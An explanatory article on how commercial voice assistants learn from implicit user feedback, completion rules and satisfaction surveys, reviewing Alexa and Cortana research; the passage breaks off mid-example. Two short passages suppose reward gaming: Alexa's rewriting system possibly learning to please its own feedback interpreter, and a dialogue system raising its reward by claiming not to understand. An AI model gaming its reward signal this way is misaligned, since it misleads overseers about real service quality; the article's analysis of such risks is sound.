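# How commercial digital assistants learn from task completion, satisfaction surveys and long-term usage

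## What feedback do users give a digital assistant, and why do companies train on it?

A digital assistant is a program that carries out requests in ordinary language, usually spoken, such as playing a song, setting an alarm or turning off a light. The best-known examples are Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana. Their makers improve them partly by watching how people react. Users stop a song they didn't ask for, rephrase a request after a useless answer, say "no" when the assistant asks whether the answer helped, or give up on the device over some months. Engineers turn reactions like these into training labels, which mark a response as good or bad, and use them to adjust the assistant's models.

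Most of the published research dates from about 2015 to 2024 and describes assistants that companies built as chains of separate models. Companies have since moved towards assistants built on large language models, which do much of the work that the separate models did. This section starts with the older design because companies developed their methods for learning from users to address its weaknesses.

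### From the wake word to the reply

The device first has to detect that someone is talking to it. Apple says Siri uses a small detector on the device that listens for "Siri" or "Hey Siri" and discards any audio without the phrase. Larger models then check the remaining audio, since "seriously" or "cereal" can trigger the detector.

Speech recognition turns the audio into text. Language understanding turns the text into a domain, an intent and any named items. In *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020), for example, "Play a song by Taylor Swift" becomes the music domain, the intent to play a song, and Taylor Swift as the artist. Entity resolution then matches each name to an entry in a catalogue, such as one recording among all those with the same title. The assistant routes the request to a skill, the back-end application that carries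 it out, then composes a reply and speaks it. *A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the conventional design in this order, using Amazon's Alexa as its case.

A mistake early in an assistant's chain of components carries through to its response. In an example from *FPI* ("failure point isolation"; Khaziev, Shahid and colleagues, 2022), a user asks an assistant to open the garage door. Speech recognition transcribes "garage" as "garbage", every later component works from the wrong word, and the assistant tells the user that no door of that name exists.

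Other failures involve no misunderstanding. Cortana correctly interpreted "delete my 6am alarm" as a request to delete an alarm, but its alarm skill could not delete alarms at the time, so the user got web results. In *An Overview of End-to-End Language Understanding and Dialog Management*, Sarikaya, Crook and colleagues (2016) had human judges score Cortana's responses from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as a success. Alarm requests succeeded 64.3% of the time, or 92.9% when the researchers excluded requests that Cortana had no means of fulfilling.

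These failures look much alike to the person speaking, because in each one the assistant did something other than what they wanted. The reply sometimes reveals the cause, as "garbage" does, but often it doesn't. *Different Types of Voice User Interface Failures* (2020) compared developers' categories of failure with the coarser ones that users described in interviews. When the system had picked the wrong intent, 68.8% of the failures fell into the users' category "reason unknown".

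Similar user reactions can have different causes. For *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants* (Sano, Kaji and Sassano, 2017), an expert developer examined 1,000 pairs of similar consecutive requests to a Japanese-language assistant and identified the cause of each. Speech recognition errors accounted for 31.7% of the pairs and language understanding errors for 17.3%. In 38.7% nothing had gone wrong, and the user was typically refining a search or asking for tomorrow's weather after today's. Requests for unsupported actions made up under 1%, which Sano and colleagues attribute to people giving up when an assistant tells them it can't do something. If they are right, a company that learns only from repeated attempts will learn very little about the features its assistant lacks.

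A user's reaction is decent evidence that something went wrong but poor evidence of what caused it. *Self-Healing Through Error Detection, Attribution, and Retraining*, by MacLaughlin, Rumshisky and colleagues, treats finding the cause as an engineering problem in its own right, because negative feedback comes after a request has passed through several components, and someone has to work out which one to retrain.

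### The "Fearless" session

Liu and colleagues use a short session to illustrate what a user's reactions can convey. A session is a series of turns on one device with only short gaps between them, and a turn is one user request and the assistant's response.

A user asks for "Fearless", and the assistant plays the Pink Floyd song of that name. The user says "stop". This first piece of feedback is ambiguous, since people also stop music when the phone rings. The user then repeats the request, which removes most of the doubt. They still want to hear "Fearless", and the assistant presumably played the wrong song. But because the wording is identical, the assistant has no new information and plays Pink Floyd again. The user stops the song again, then says "Play Fearless by Taylor Swift" and gets it.

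That last request is a rephrase, a follow-up that puts the previous request in other words, and it is more useful than all the feedback before it. Park and colleagues distinguish signs of dissatisfaction, which engineers can use to find what needs fixing, from rephrases, which help them work out how to fix it. The two "stops" and the repeat are signs of dissatisfaction, while the rephrase supplies the missing artist. If the user then lets the song play, that is also weak positive feedback.

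Nobody in this session rated anything or said that a response was bad. The first turn looks fine by itself, because the person asked for "Fearless" and the assistant played "Fearless". Only the later turns show that something went wrong. For this reason, Amazon's feedback interpreter, the model that predicts whether each turn was a defect (a turn that left the user dissatisfied), also takes the surrounding turns as input. Liu and colleagues want it to mark both Pink Floyd turns as defects. They suspect the error came from entity resolution, which had many tracks called "Fearless" to choose from and did not take into account what this listener usually plays.

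### Kinds of feedback

All the feedback in the "Fearless" session is implicit, meaning that an engineer or a model infers satisfaction from the user's behaviour. Explicit feedback is a direct statement that a response was good or bad, which users either volunteer or give when the assistant asks. Liu and colleagues estimated the share of each kind in feedback on defective Alexa turns.

| Kind of feedback | Examples | Share on defective turns |
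|---|---|---|
| Implicit | Rephrasing, stopping a song, interrupting the reply | about 93% |
| Explicit, asked for | Answering "Did I play what you wanted?" | 4.5% |
| Explicit, volunteered | "No, not that song" | about 2.5% |

The figures cover only turns that went wrong, so they don't show how often people praise an assistant or turn up the volume on a song they like. They also depend heavily on how one separates explicit from implicit feedback, and Amazon's own researchers have done this differently. Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, count "stop" as explicit feedback because the user is directly correcting the assistant. Park and colleagues instead list follow-ups that begin with "no" or "I said" among the implicit signals. Counting "stop" as explicit would lower the 93% figure, perhaps by a lot. Still, it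 seems safe to conclude that users rarely say outright what they think of the assistant's response.

Companies put so much work into implicit feedback mainly because explicit feedback is scarce. Every session produces implicit feedback without any effort from the user, whereas a satisfaction survey interrupts the user to ask about the experience. Park and colleagues acknowledge that implicit feedback is noisy and that data is lacking on rare requests, where an assistant most needs it.

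### Why companies turned from annotators to users

The older way to improve an assistant is to pay annotators to read a sample of logged requests and responses and write down what each component should have produced. Engineers then retrain the models on these labels.

Labelling requests by hand is slow and expensive. Liu and colleagues estimate that each domain needs tens of thousands of labelled requests, and a company may want separate teams for each component, language and region, with dozens to hundreds of people on a team. Khaziev and colleagues trained their model on roughly 11.5 million hand-labelled requests in eight languages. Park and colleagues point out that a single request may need several passes: one to judge the user's experience, one to find the component at fault, and one to write the correct interpretation. One standard of correctness also doesn't cover everything an assistant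 does, because each task has its own procedure and its own form of right answer. *Automatic Online Evaluation of Intelligent Personal Assistants*, an early attempt to predict satisfaction from behaviour, starts from this difficulty. The right answer can also change while the annotators work. When a new song called "Home" becomes a hit overnight, an assistant keeps playing older songs of that name until someone intervenes by hand.

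Even if a company could afford unlimited annotation, the annotators would lack context. "How is the weather in Olympia?" has one answer in the United States and another in Greece. "Fearless" probably means a film if the request came from a television remote and a song if it came from a speaker. An annotator who doesn't know the listener's habits can only use overall popularity to guess which song. Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues, in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants*, raise the same worry about third-party judges of search results, who know little about what the searcher wanted.

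Khaziev and colleagues measured how accurately individual non-expert annotators label an assistant's errors. They compared these labels with ones settled by several annotators and a set of models, with a highly trained annotator deciding where these disagreed. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The non-experts scored 91.6 at recognising requests that the assistant had handled correctly, but only 44.0 at spotting errors of language understanding and 33.8 at spotting errors over named items. These scores show that people find it hardest to supply the labels engineers need to repair a particular component. They don't show that annotators are bad judges of satisfaction, because locating a fault is harder than noticing that a user is annoyed.

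Perhaps the strongest objection to relying on annotators is that they label one component at a time, and a component can improve by its own measure while the assistant gets worse. In "play dancing on my own tiesto remix", an annotator would correctly separate the song from the artist. But if the music service needs the whole phrase as a title, a language-understanding model that learns the correct split will break a request that used to work. User feedback can reflect this failure because users react to the result of the whole system.

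Companies also give privacy as a reason to train on user feedback. Home recordings can be sensitive, and Liu and colleagues note that regulations may allow annotators to hear only the requests of users who consented. Those users may not be representative, so models trained on their requests may work poorly for other people. Park and colleagues write that their method raises minimal privacy concerns because no human annotates the data. Removing annotators does limit who hears the recordings, but it doesn't settle whether the company should keep and process them.

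Alexa's training still depends partly on annotators. Its original models needed hand-labelled data before there were any users to learn from. Amazon also fine-tuned the feedback interpreter on people's judgements of satisfaction, and annotators labelled a further 20,000 turns to check its output. Users now supply most of the data, but the interpreter's standard for what counts as a defect in their interactions still comes partly from annotators.

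### Completion, satisfaction and preference

Task completion, satisfaction and preference are different things that are easy to confuse. For example, a user may stop complaining without having got what they wanted. A task is complete if the assistant did what the user asked. A user is satisfied if they are content with the experience. A user prefers a response if they would choose it over a particular alternative.

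Task completion and user satisfaction don't always match. In the Pink Floyd turns, the assistant did exactly what was asked without satisfying anyone. A person who drops an errand halfway may still be quite happy with the help they got. In their study of Cortana, Kiseleva and colleagues found that the link between completion and satisfaction depends on the task. Completion matters a great deal for a phone call, but satisfaction with planning a night out depends on how much effort the user had to spend. Behaviour can also be misleading. Someone who walks away after hearing whether they need a jacket tomorrow behaves just like someone who gave up in disgust.

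Published work does not always distinguish user satisfaction from task completion. Sarikaya and colleagues refer to user dissatisfaction when they discuss their judges' scores for Cortana, though no user supplied a score. The scores are closer to a measure of whether an outside observer thought the task was completed.

Preference requires more than either, because it involves a comparison. A preference label is a training record that marks one response to a request as better than another. Web search engines collect something close to this when people click on some results and pass over others. Liu and colleagues describe how search engineers turn those clicks into pairs of documents, one preferred to the other. A voice assistant normally gives a single response, so a user who accepts it has no alternative to compare it with and might have liked another one better.

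The "Fearless" session is unusually close to a real comparison because the same person rejected one recording and asked for another within a few turns, but the two recordings answered different requests. To turn the session into a preference label for "play Fearless", an engineer has to assume that the user meant Taylor Swift all along. Even then, the label may not hold for other listeners. The assumption is plausible here but much less so in a case that Ponnusamy and colleagues mention, where the assistant mishears "Imagine Dragons" as "maj and dragons" and some users give up and say "play pop music". Those users may be content with the pop music, but they would still have preferred Imagine Dragons.

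## How does an assistant infer that a task was completed?

An assistant's logs record whether a skill ran, such as whether the music service started a song or the alarm skill saved an alarm for 6am, but not whether it was the song or alarm the user wanted. Engineers have to infer that from what the user did next, either by writing a rule for each kind of request or by training a model on whole sessions.

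### Completion rules

*Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (Park, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) gives three examples of such rules. A song counts as a success if it plays for 30 seconds. A request for directions counts if the driver doesn't change the destination or cancel the route within about 15 seconds. A ticket booking counts if it goes through and the customer doesn't cancel within about 5 minutes. Apple used the same 30-second mark to label the names in Siri's music requests, according to Liu and colleagues.

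Under each rule, a task counts as completed if a certain event occurs and nobody undoes it within a set period. A longer period catches more late corrections, but also more changes of mind that have nothing to do with the assistant.

The music rule counts the wrong song as a success if the listener is in the shower and leaves it playing. It also counts a correct choice as a failure when the listener only wanted to hear the intro. Fifteen seconds is very short for directions, since a driver heading for the wrong one of two Station Roads may not notice for several miles. The booking rule detects a wrong date if the customer notices it on the confirmation screen, but not if they notice it in an email that evening. It also counts a good booking as a failure if the customer's friend then says they can't come.

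All three rules assume that a dissatisfied person will soon do something about it, but many requests leave nothing to undo. Someone who asks for the height of Everest and gets the height of K2 has no route to change or booking to cancel, and may not know the answer was wrong.

The argument for writing rules for each skill is that success looks different in each one. Park and colleagues note that some signs of dissatisfaction are much the same across skills, while good evidence of satisfaction often depends on knowing what the skill does. But Alexa had tens of thousands of skills from outside developers in 2020, and someone would have to write and maintain a rule for each. Park and colleagues left these rules out of their model and listed them as future work.

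### Learning from the shape of a conversation

In *Automatic Online Evaluation of Intelligent Assistants* (2015), Jiang, Awadallah and colleagues looked for a measure that would work for any task. They recruited 60 student interns at a US technology company and gave each ten tasks to do with Cortana on a Windows phone, such as texting James to say they were stuck in traffic. The researchers described the tasks aloud because people in a pilot study had simply read the written instructions to the phone. Participants could stop when they had finished or no longer wanted to continue. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, which gave the researchers 600 sessions rated by the users themselves.

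One method ignores the wording of an exchange and records only the sequence of actions. It classifies each request as a command, a yes or no, an answer to a question, or a choice from a list, so "Call James" and "Where is the nearest pharmacy" are both commands. It also classifies each of the assistant's responses as an action, such as carrying out the request, asking for confirmation, offering a list or falling back on a web search.

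Jiang and colleagues then estimated how probable each action is given the two actions before it, once for satisfied sessions and once for dissatisfied ones. For a session S made up of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ and a label L, the model multiplies these probabilities together:

P(S | L) = P(a₁ | L) × P(a₂ | a₁, L) × P(a₃ | a₁, a₂, L) × … × P(aₙ | aₙ₋₂, aₙ₋₁, L)

It then picks the label under which the session was more probable, optionally taking into account how common each label is.

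Sessions in which Cortana carried out the first command straight away were 3.84 times as probable among satisfied users as among dissatisfied ones. For sessions that ended with a command leading to a web search, the ratio was 0.08. A further request after Cortana had carried out an action was usually a sign of dissatisfaction, because it tended to mean that Cortana had done the wrong thing. However, most dissatisfied sessions also ended with Cortana carrying out an action, so a model that counts a session as successful whenever the assistant acts and the user then stops talking will miss most of the failures.

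On device tasks such as calls, alarms and directions, the sequence of actions alone predicted satisfaction with 82% accuracy. Adding other signals raised this to 88.6%. The most useful of these described the requests themselves, such as the number per session, which averaged 1.7 for satisfied users and 4.1 for dissatisfied users. The researchers also compared how requests sound, so that "WhatsApp" followed by a misheard "what's up" counts as a repeat. They checked whether people slowed their speech, which happened more often when Cortana had misheard them. Clicks, the main signal in web search, were almost useless because people rarely tapped anything.

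These accuracy figures probably overstate how well the method works. The participants worked in a quiet room on goals that someone else had set, and the researchers split the sessions at random, so the same person's sessions could appear in both training and test data.

The study also shifted the target from task completion to satisfaction, which depends only partly on completion. Participants rated both their satisfaction and their success at each task, and on device tasks the two ratings had a correlation of 0.69, which is strong but well short of perfect. Jiang and colleagues chose satisfaction because it tracked whether people became more or less interested in using Cortana over the half hour, while success ratings only identified the people who lost interest. Most later work has kept satisfaction as the target.

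### Touch, voice and reading time

The next Cortana study, *Predicting User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues, 2016), examined longer errands, such as choosing a holiday destination, checking its weather, finding a hotel and getting directions. Another 60 students did 540 tasks and rated each one. The researchers counted a rating of 4 or 5 as satisfaction, and 64% of the tasks met that threshold.

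The researchers collected new signals from the touchscreen by logging swipes and measuring how long each answer was displayed, weighted by the fraction of the screen it filled. An answer that fills a third of the screen for 3 seconds, two thirds for 6 seconds and a fifth for 2 seconds gets 1 + 4 + 0.4 = 5.4 seconds of reading time.

| Signals given to the model | Accuracy | Share of dissatisfied tasks it caught |
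|---|---|---|
| Requests and clicks | 70.6% | 30% |
| Plus how alike successive requests sound | 78.5% | 66% |
| Plus touch and reading time | 78.8% | 63% |
| Plus the same signals from web results pages, kept separate | 80.8% | 73% |

Kiseleva and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 71% to 81%. Nearly eight of those ten points came from comparing the sound of successive requests, which Jiang and colleagues had already done. Touch and reading time added only 0.3 points until the model also had separate data on web results pages. These figures suggest that Kiseleva and colleagues are wrong to give touch most of the credit.

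Structured answers and ordinary web results need to be considered separately because not scrolling can mean that someone is reading or that they have given up, depending on what is on the screen. When Cortana replied with a structured answer, such as a list of restaurants, people who kept more of it in view tended to be satisfied (a correlation of 0.35). When Cortana sent them to web results, the same behaviour went with dissatisfaction (−0.35). Kiseleva and colleagues suggest that people who land on a web page and don't scroll never wanted to be there, because Cortana had misheard them or lost track of the conversation.

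### Speakers without a screen

A basic smart speaker has no clicks, swipes or reading time to log, so Hashemi, Williams and colleagues (2018) relied on the words of the requests in *Measuring User Satisfaction on Smart Speaker Intelligent Assistants*. They used over 1,700 real sessions from autumn 2017, containing 3,105 tasks. Users had not rated the sessions, so the researchers paid three to five people to judge each one and counted a task as satisfactory if at least 60% of its requests were.

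Standard methods for turning words into numbers were a poor fit for this job because they place words close together if they appear in similar contexts. "Yes" ends up near "no" and "start" near "stop", although these differences show whether someone is happy. Hashemi and colleagues therefore trained their word representations on about 900,000 requests that people had labelled with the user's intent, such as confirming or rejecting. A neural network then processed the requests in each task in order.

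The network reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for a simple rule that counts a task as a failure if the user's last request rephrases the one before. Based on the paper's figures, about 65% of the tasks were satisfactory, so a model that always guessed "satisfied" would beat the rephrase rule and come within seven points of the network. The judges' agreement on satisfaction was only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which also limited what any model could achieve.

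In the earlier laboratory studies, users were less satisfied with tasks that took more requests. On the speakers, however, 77% of tasks with three or more requests were satisfactory, compared with 60% of tasks with only one. Hashemi and colleagues suspect that in many short tasks the assistant lost the context and the user gave up. People may also keep trying for longer in a laboratory than at home. Some of the difference could come from the labelling, since a task with three requests can include one failure and still pass the 60% threshold for a satisfactory task, while a task with one request can't.

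### Amazon's feedback interpreter

The Cortana researchers chose most of their signals by hand, whereas Amazon's feedback interpreter learns from the text of the session. In the first Pink Floyd turn of the "Fearless" session, for example, the user asked for the song and got the wrong one.

The input is a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts with a start marker, followed by the requests and responses in order, with markers separating the user's words from Alexa's. It covers the turn in question and up to two turns on either side. For the first Pink Floyd turn, it includes the "stop" and the repeated request but not the later rephrase with Taylor Swift's name. For the second Pink Floyd turn, it includes the rephrase.

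Every turn also gets a time bin, which is 0 for the turn being judged, negative for earlier turns and positive for later ones. The bins matter because a "stop" after three seconds suggests something different from one after forty minutes, even though the text is the same.

The model converts each token into a list of numbers and adds two more lists, one for its position in the sequence and one for its time bin. The result goes through RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The interpreter uses RoBERTa's output at the start marker, which summarizes the turn in its context, to predict whether the turn was a defect. It then repeats this for the next turn, with new time bins.

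Training has two stages. In pretraining, engineers hide some of the words in millions of sessions collected over several weeks, and the model learns to fill them in. This needs no labels and teaches the model how sessions usually go. In fine-tuning, the model learns to predict defects from annotators' judgements of user satisfaction. Liu and colleagues found that the ways people react stayed fairly stable over time, so the interpreter didn't need frequent retraining.

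The interpreter needs later turns to label a failure, so it can do so only after the failure has happened. It also works from transcripts, so it cannot use the slower, more careful speech that helped Jiang and colleagues. In a separate Alexa project, Park and colleagues trained a similar model on users' answers to survey questions.

### Is the interpreter as good as annotators?

Liu and colleagues checked the interpreter against annotators' judgments on a random sample of 20,000 turns. They compared turns with and without query rewriting, in which Alexa silently replaces a request with wording that is more likely to succeed. Rewriting reduced the defect rate by 19.8% as measured by the interpreter and by 17.1% as measured by the annotators.

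| Domain | Interpreter | Annotators | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 26.5% | 24.2% | +2.3 |
| Knowledge | 24.4% | 22.4% | +2.0 |
| Music | 12.5% | 14.2% | −1.7 |
| Smart home | 22.6% | 21.2% | +1.4 |
| Shopping | 15.4% | 14.2% | +1.2 |
| Global | 13.3% | 12.2% | +1.1 |
| Notifications | 11.3% | 10.6% | +0.7 |
| General media | 18.2% | 18.2% | 0 |
| All domains | 19.8% | 17.1% | +2.7 |

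The paper concludes that the interpreter is "on par" with manual annotation and removes the need for people in defect detection. It names knowledge, video and shopping as the domains with the biggest gaps, and explains that annotators often had to search the web to understand these requests. The gaps in knowledge and video were among the biggest, but music and smart home had larger gaps than shopping.

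The overall gap of 2.7 points between the interpreter and the annotators is larger than the gap in any single domain, which suggests that the two totals weight the domains differently. A plain average of the eight domains matches the annotators' total of 17.1% but gives 18.0% for the interpreter, which narrows the gap to 0.9 points.

The bigger problem is that the check compares two averages. If the annotators and the interpreter each marked 100 turns as defective without rewriting and 80 with it, both sets of labels would show a 20% reduction, even if they had no defective turns in common. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the labels matched on individual turns, or a margin of error.

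So the check is decent evidence that Amazon can use the interpreter to compare two versions of Alexa across a lot of traffic. It is much weaker evidence that the label on any particular turn is right, and training depends on those labels. Close agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be between independent judges, because the interpreter learned from annotators what counts as a defect. If annotators misjudge what users wanted, the interpreter probably makes the same mistakes.

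In six of the eight domains, rewriting produced a larger improvement in the interpreter's ratings than in the annotators'. This could be chance. But Alexa's rewriting system learns partly from the interpreter's ratings, so it may have learned to produce turns that the interpreter rates highly. This is worth checking regularly, and Liu and colleagues recommend periodic monitoring with a small amount of annotation.

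### Silence, leaving and rephrasing

Most of the remaining errors come from behaviour with more than one plausible meaning, such as leaving a results page without clicking. Search researchers call this "good abandonment" when the person leaves because the page has already answered their question. On a phone, the display can help to distinguish these people from those who gave up, as it did for Kiseleva and colleagues.

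Task completion is much harder to infer on a speaker. Hashemi and colleagues found that 54% of tasks consisted of a single request, and their judges considered about 60% of these satisfactory. The other 40% also ended after one request and one response, so an engineer who treats the lack of a follow-up as success would misjudge them.

The assistant's own response can help show whether a task was completed. "Sorry, I can't send messages here" is a fairly clear sign of failure, even without further comment from the user. Hashemi and colleagues left responses out because the company controls them. Amazon's interpreter includes them, which should help it with users who say nothing more. But if a team rewrote Alexa's apologies to sound more cheerful, the measured defect rate might fall without anyone getting better service.

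Silence in reply to a direct question is ambiguous. When Alexa asked users whether it had answered their question, many didn't reply. Annotators who reviewed these turns for Park and colleagues judged most of them satisfying. But Alexa couldn't ask users who had already interrupted it or told it to stop, so the turns it asked about were already better than average.

Rephrasing looks like a more dependable sign of trouble, but many of the request pairs in the Japanese study by Sano and colleagues involved no error, such as "Turn on Wi-Fi" followed by "Turn off Wi-Fi". The way users changed the request helps somewhat to show whether there was an error, although swapping one phrase for another was the most common change in both cases. After a speech recognition error, 74% of users swapped phrases and 8% added words, compared with 58% and 27% when nothing had gone wrong.

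Words added to a repeated request are especially hard to interpret. Kiseleva and colleagues found that people were more likely to be satisfied when their next request contained the whole of the previous one (a correlation of 0.45), presumably because they were narrowing down a search that was going well. But people also add words to correct a mistake. The user who followed "Play Fearless" with "Play Fearless by Taylor Swift" had just heard the wrong song twice.

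Rephrases also give a skewed picture of what goes wrong. Speech recognition caused 57% of the errors behind Sano and colleagues' rephrase pairs. They compare this with a 2017 count by Sarikaya of all errors in an assistant, whether or not the user tried again, where speech recognition caused only 12%. Unsupported requests accounted for 1.4% of the errors behind the pairs and 14% of those in Sarikaya's count. The two counts may well cover different assistants, which could explain some of the gap, but the contrast fits Sano and colleagues' view that people seldom retry an unsupported request.

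### Reading behaviour with a large language model

The same ambiguities appear in newer products such as AI overviews, the generated summaries that a search engine places above its ordinary results. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from users' behaviour how satisfied they were with these summaries. They used 554 searches from a laboratory study with 31 participants and 6,589 from a commercial search engine, where users could rate the overview from 1 to 5 in a pop-up.

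In ordinary web search, spending more than 30 seconds on a page after clicking it is a classic sign of satisfaction. With an AI overview, the same behavior could mean that the overview left something out and the user had to look elsewhere, or that it interested the user enough to read more, and a fixed time threshold can't distinguish between the two.

Wang and colleagues used a large language model to predict users' ratings. The model receives the search, the overview, a written description of each user action, and the text of any page the user viewed or clicked. It first interprets each action as a good sign, a bad sign or neither, then predicts a rating. For the commercial data, the researchers also trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for predictions close to the user's real rating and for interpreting the most influential actions as a stronger model did.

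On the commercial data, a fixed rule based on reading time had a correlation of 0.29 with users' ratings, and a rule based on clicks and rephrased searches had a correlation of 0.18. Conventional machine learning models that combined many signals reached about 0.41, and the new method reached 0.46. Removing behaviour from an untrained version of the method lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.35 on the commercial data and from 0.41 to 0.29 in the laboratory, so behaviour clearly contributed something.

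This is an improvement over fixed rules, but a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in people's ratings, and the predictions were off by an average of 1.1 points on a five-point scale. It is also hard to know whether the model interprets individual actions correctly. The reference interpretations came from a stronger model and were also guesses, which the researchers kept only when they led to the right overall rating. Users had rated their satisfaction with the overview, but nobody had asked them why they clicked on a particular page.

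## How do satisfaction surveys become training labels?

People soon tire of being asked whether they are satisfied, so an assistant can survey only a small share of its users. Engineers usually fit a formula or a model to the answers to predict how everyone else would have responded.

### PARADISE

An early version of this idea came from AT&T, when spoken assistants were telephone services that looked up trains or read out email. *PARADISE* (1997), by Walker, Litman and colleagues, starts by comparing two train-timetable services. One checked each detail with the caller before moving on. The other included its checks in the next question, which made calls about half as long but led to more failures. Deciding which service was better required knowing how much callers cared about success relative to speed.

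PARADISE lets the callers' survey answers decide. It scores a conversation as task success minus various costs, each with its own weight:

Performance = α × N(κ) − [w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + … + wₙ × N(cₙ)]

The costs c₁, c₂ and so on are things like the number of utterances, or the number of utterances spent repairing a misunderstanding. N converts each measure into standard deviations above or below its average, so that seconds and utterances can go into the same sum. Task success is κ (kappa), which compares the details exchanged in a set of conversations, such as the departure city, with the details the callers needed:

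κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Here P(A) is the share of details that match and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. A κ of 1 means every detail matched, and 0 means the service did no better than guessing. The weights α and w come from a linear regression that predicts survey ratings from success and costs.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with 16 invented callers. Service A has higher average task success than service B (κ of 0.83 against 0.66), but its calls average 27 repair utterances, against 10 for B. Callers rate A at 2 and B at 3.5. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of −0.78. It drops the total number of utterances because that number largely duplicates the repair count. A is 0.24 standard deviations above average on success and 0.69 above average on repairs, so it scores 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44. B scores +0.44.

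Once the weights are known, the formula can score further conversations without a survey, which Walker and colleagues present as an advantage. They also warn against applying the weights to other services or tasks.

The scores can then serve as a training signal. Walker, in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, did this with ELVIS, a service that read people's email to them over the phone. In 219 training calls, ELVIS tried out different strategies, such as guiding callers step by step or letting them take the lead. Callers then answered questions about whether ELVIS had understood them, whether the pace was right and whether they would use it regularly. The regression produced this formula:

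Performance = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

A rejection is a turn in which ELVIS told the caller it hadn't understood. Walker used each call's score as its final reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm worked backwards from it to estimate which earlier choices led to high scores. ELVIS learned to guide callers step by step and to read out the first matching message straight away. Six new callers then made 18 calls to the improved ELVIS and were more satisfied than the training callers, though with so few people the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047).

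The formula accounted for 39% of the variation in satisfaction, so the reward didn't reflect most of the differences in how callers felt. It also gave a positive weight to rejections, when ELVIS told callers it hadn't understood them. This may be because the recognition score already took rejections into account. A system with more freedom than ELVIS could still have raised its reward by claiming not to understand. ELVIS also relied partly on surveys, since "completion" was the caller's own report of whether they had finished the task.

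### "Did I answer your question?"

Amazon built a much larger system for Alexa on the same principle. Someone who asked when it would stop raining in New York might hear the forecast followed by "Did I answer your question?" The system labelled the forecast as satisfying if the person said "yes" and as a defect if they said "no".

Park and colleagues enabled the question for 43 intents and asked it in 0.01% of requests, or one in 10,000. They still collected 1.3 million answers, while annotators labelled 0.5 million turns. If the rate applied to every request with one of those intents, Alexa must have handled at least 13 billion such requests, so a small company couldn't copy the method at that rate.

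The researchers trained two models of the same design, one on the answers and one on the annotations. Like Amazon's feedback interpreter, each model uses the surrounding session to predict whether a turn left the user dissatisfied. Before training the first model, the researchers deleted the survey question and the reply from each session. Otherwise the model could have learned only that people who say "no" are dissatisfied, which wouldn't help with the other 9,999 requests, where there is no survey.

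To label a turn, the system uses the first of these that is available:

1. The user's own answer, if it was a clear yes or no.
2. The prediction of the model trained on answers, if the request is of a kind that Alexa asks about and the model is confident enough.
3. The prediction of the model trained on annotations, which covers every kind of request.

Park and colleagues measured precision, the share of flagged turns that really were defects, and recall, the share of real defects that the system flagged. The annotation-trained model had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.47 by itself. The full system reached 0.81 and 0.60. For every 1,000 real defects, that works out as follows:

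| | Annotation-trained model alone | Full system with survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 466 | 599 |
| Defects missed | 534 | 401 |
| Good turns wrongly flagged | 138 | 145 |

The survey-trained model therefore helped to find 133 more defects and raised about seven more false alarms. This is a worthwhile tradeoff, although the system still missed two in five defects.

Almost none of the improvement came from using people's answers directly, because only one request in 10,000 had an answer. Park and colleagues also simulated a survey rate of 10%, a thousand times higher. Even then, direct answers combined with the annotation-trained model would have found only 508 of the 1,000 defects. Training a model on the answers Amazon already had helped more than this increase in surveys would have helped without such a model.

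The gain was uneven, however. When the researchers averaged the 20 largest domains with equal weight, recall rose only from 0.54 to 0.60, which suggests that the busiest domains benefited most. The test also somewhat favoured the survey-trained model, because for requests that Alexa could ask about, the researchers treated users' yes and no answers as the truth, and the model had been trained to predict such answers. Using these answers is reasonable if users are the best judges of their own satisfaction, but it doesn't show how well the model works for people who wouldn't have answered.

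### Do users and annotators agree?

To check the quality of users' yes-or-no answers, annotators judged the same turns. Annotators and users agreed 97.4% of the time, but κ, the statistic PARADISE uses for task success, was only 0.79.

The gap arises because nearly everyone said "yes". Park and colleagues don't give the full breakdown, but if users and annotators were dissatisfied equally often, 1,000 turns would divide roughly like this:

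| | Annotator: satisfied | Annotator: dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| User says yes | 921 | 13 |
| User says no | 13 | 53 |

An annotator who marked every turn as satisfying without reading it would agree with users 93.4% of the time but have a kappa (κ) of 0. Two people who each marked a random 93.4% of turns as satisfying would agree about 88% of the time. Kappa measures how far the observed agreement moves from that 88% towards 100%, and the observed 97.4% is about four fifths of the way.

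For training, the bottom row matters most, because Amazon wanted the system to find defects. On these figures, annotators would consider 13 of the users' 66 complaints unfounded, or about one in five. That is still decent agreement, but much less impressive than the headline figure.

### Silence and interruptions

About 35% of the prompts that Park and colleagues examined produced no usable yes-or-no answer. The largest group of these went to users who didn't respond, most of whom had seemed satisfied to annotators.

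*Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) reaches the opposite conclusion about a customer chat service. The researchers trained a model on chats that customers had rated, then applied it to the much larger number of unrated chats. It predicted that most customers who hadn't left a rating were dissatisfied. Both findings could be right, since someone who has just heard a weather forecast has less reason to be angry than someone who needed customer service. But neither study measured the satisfaction of these silent users directly, since one relied on annotators and the other on a model trained only on rated chats.

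A more serious problem is the people who interrupt, whom Alexa never asks. Amazon considered the question unnatural at that point, which is fair enough, but these are often the people with the most to complain about. The result can be a worse answer with a better score. Suppose Alexa tries two answers on 1,000 users each, and everyone it asks replies honestly:

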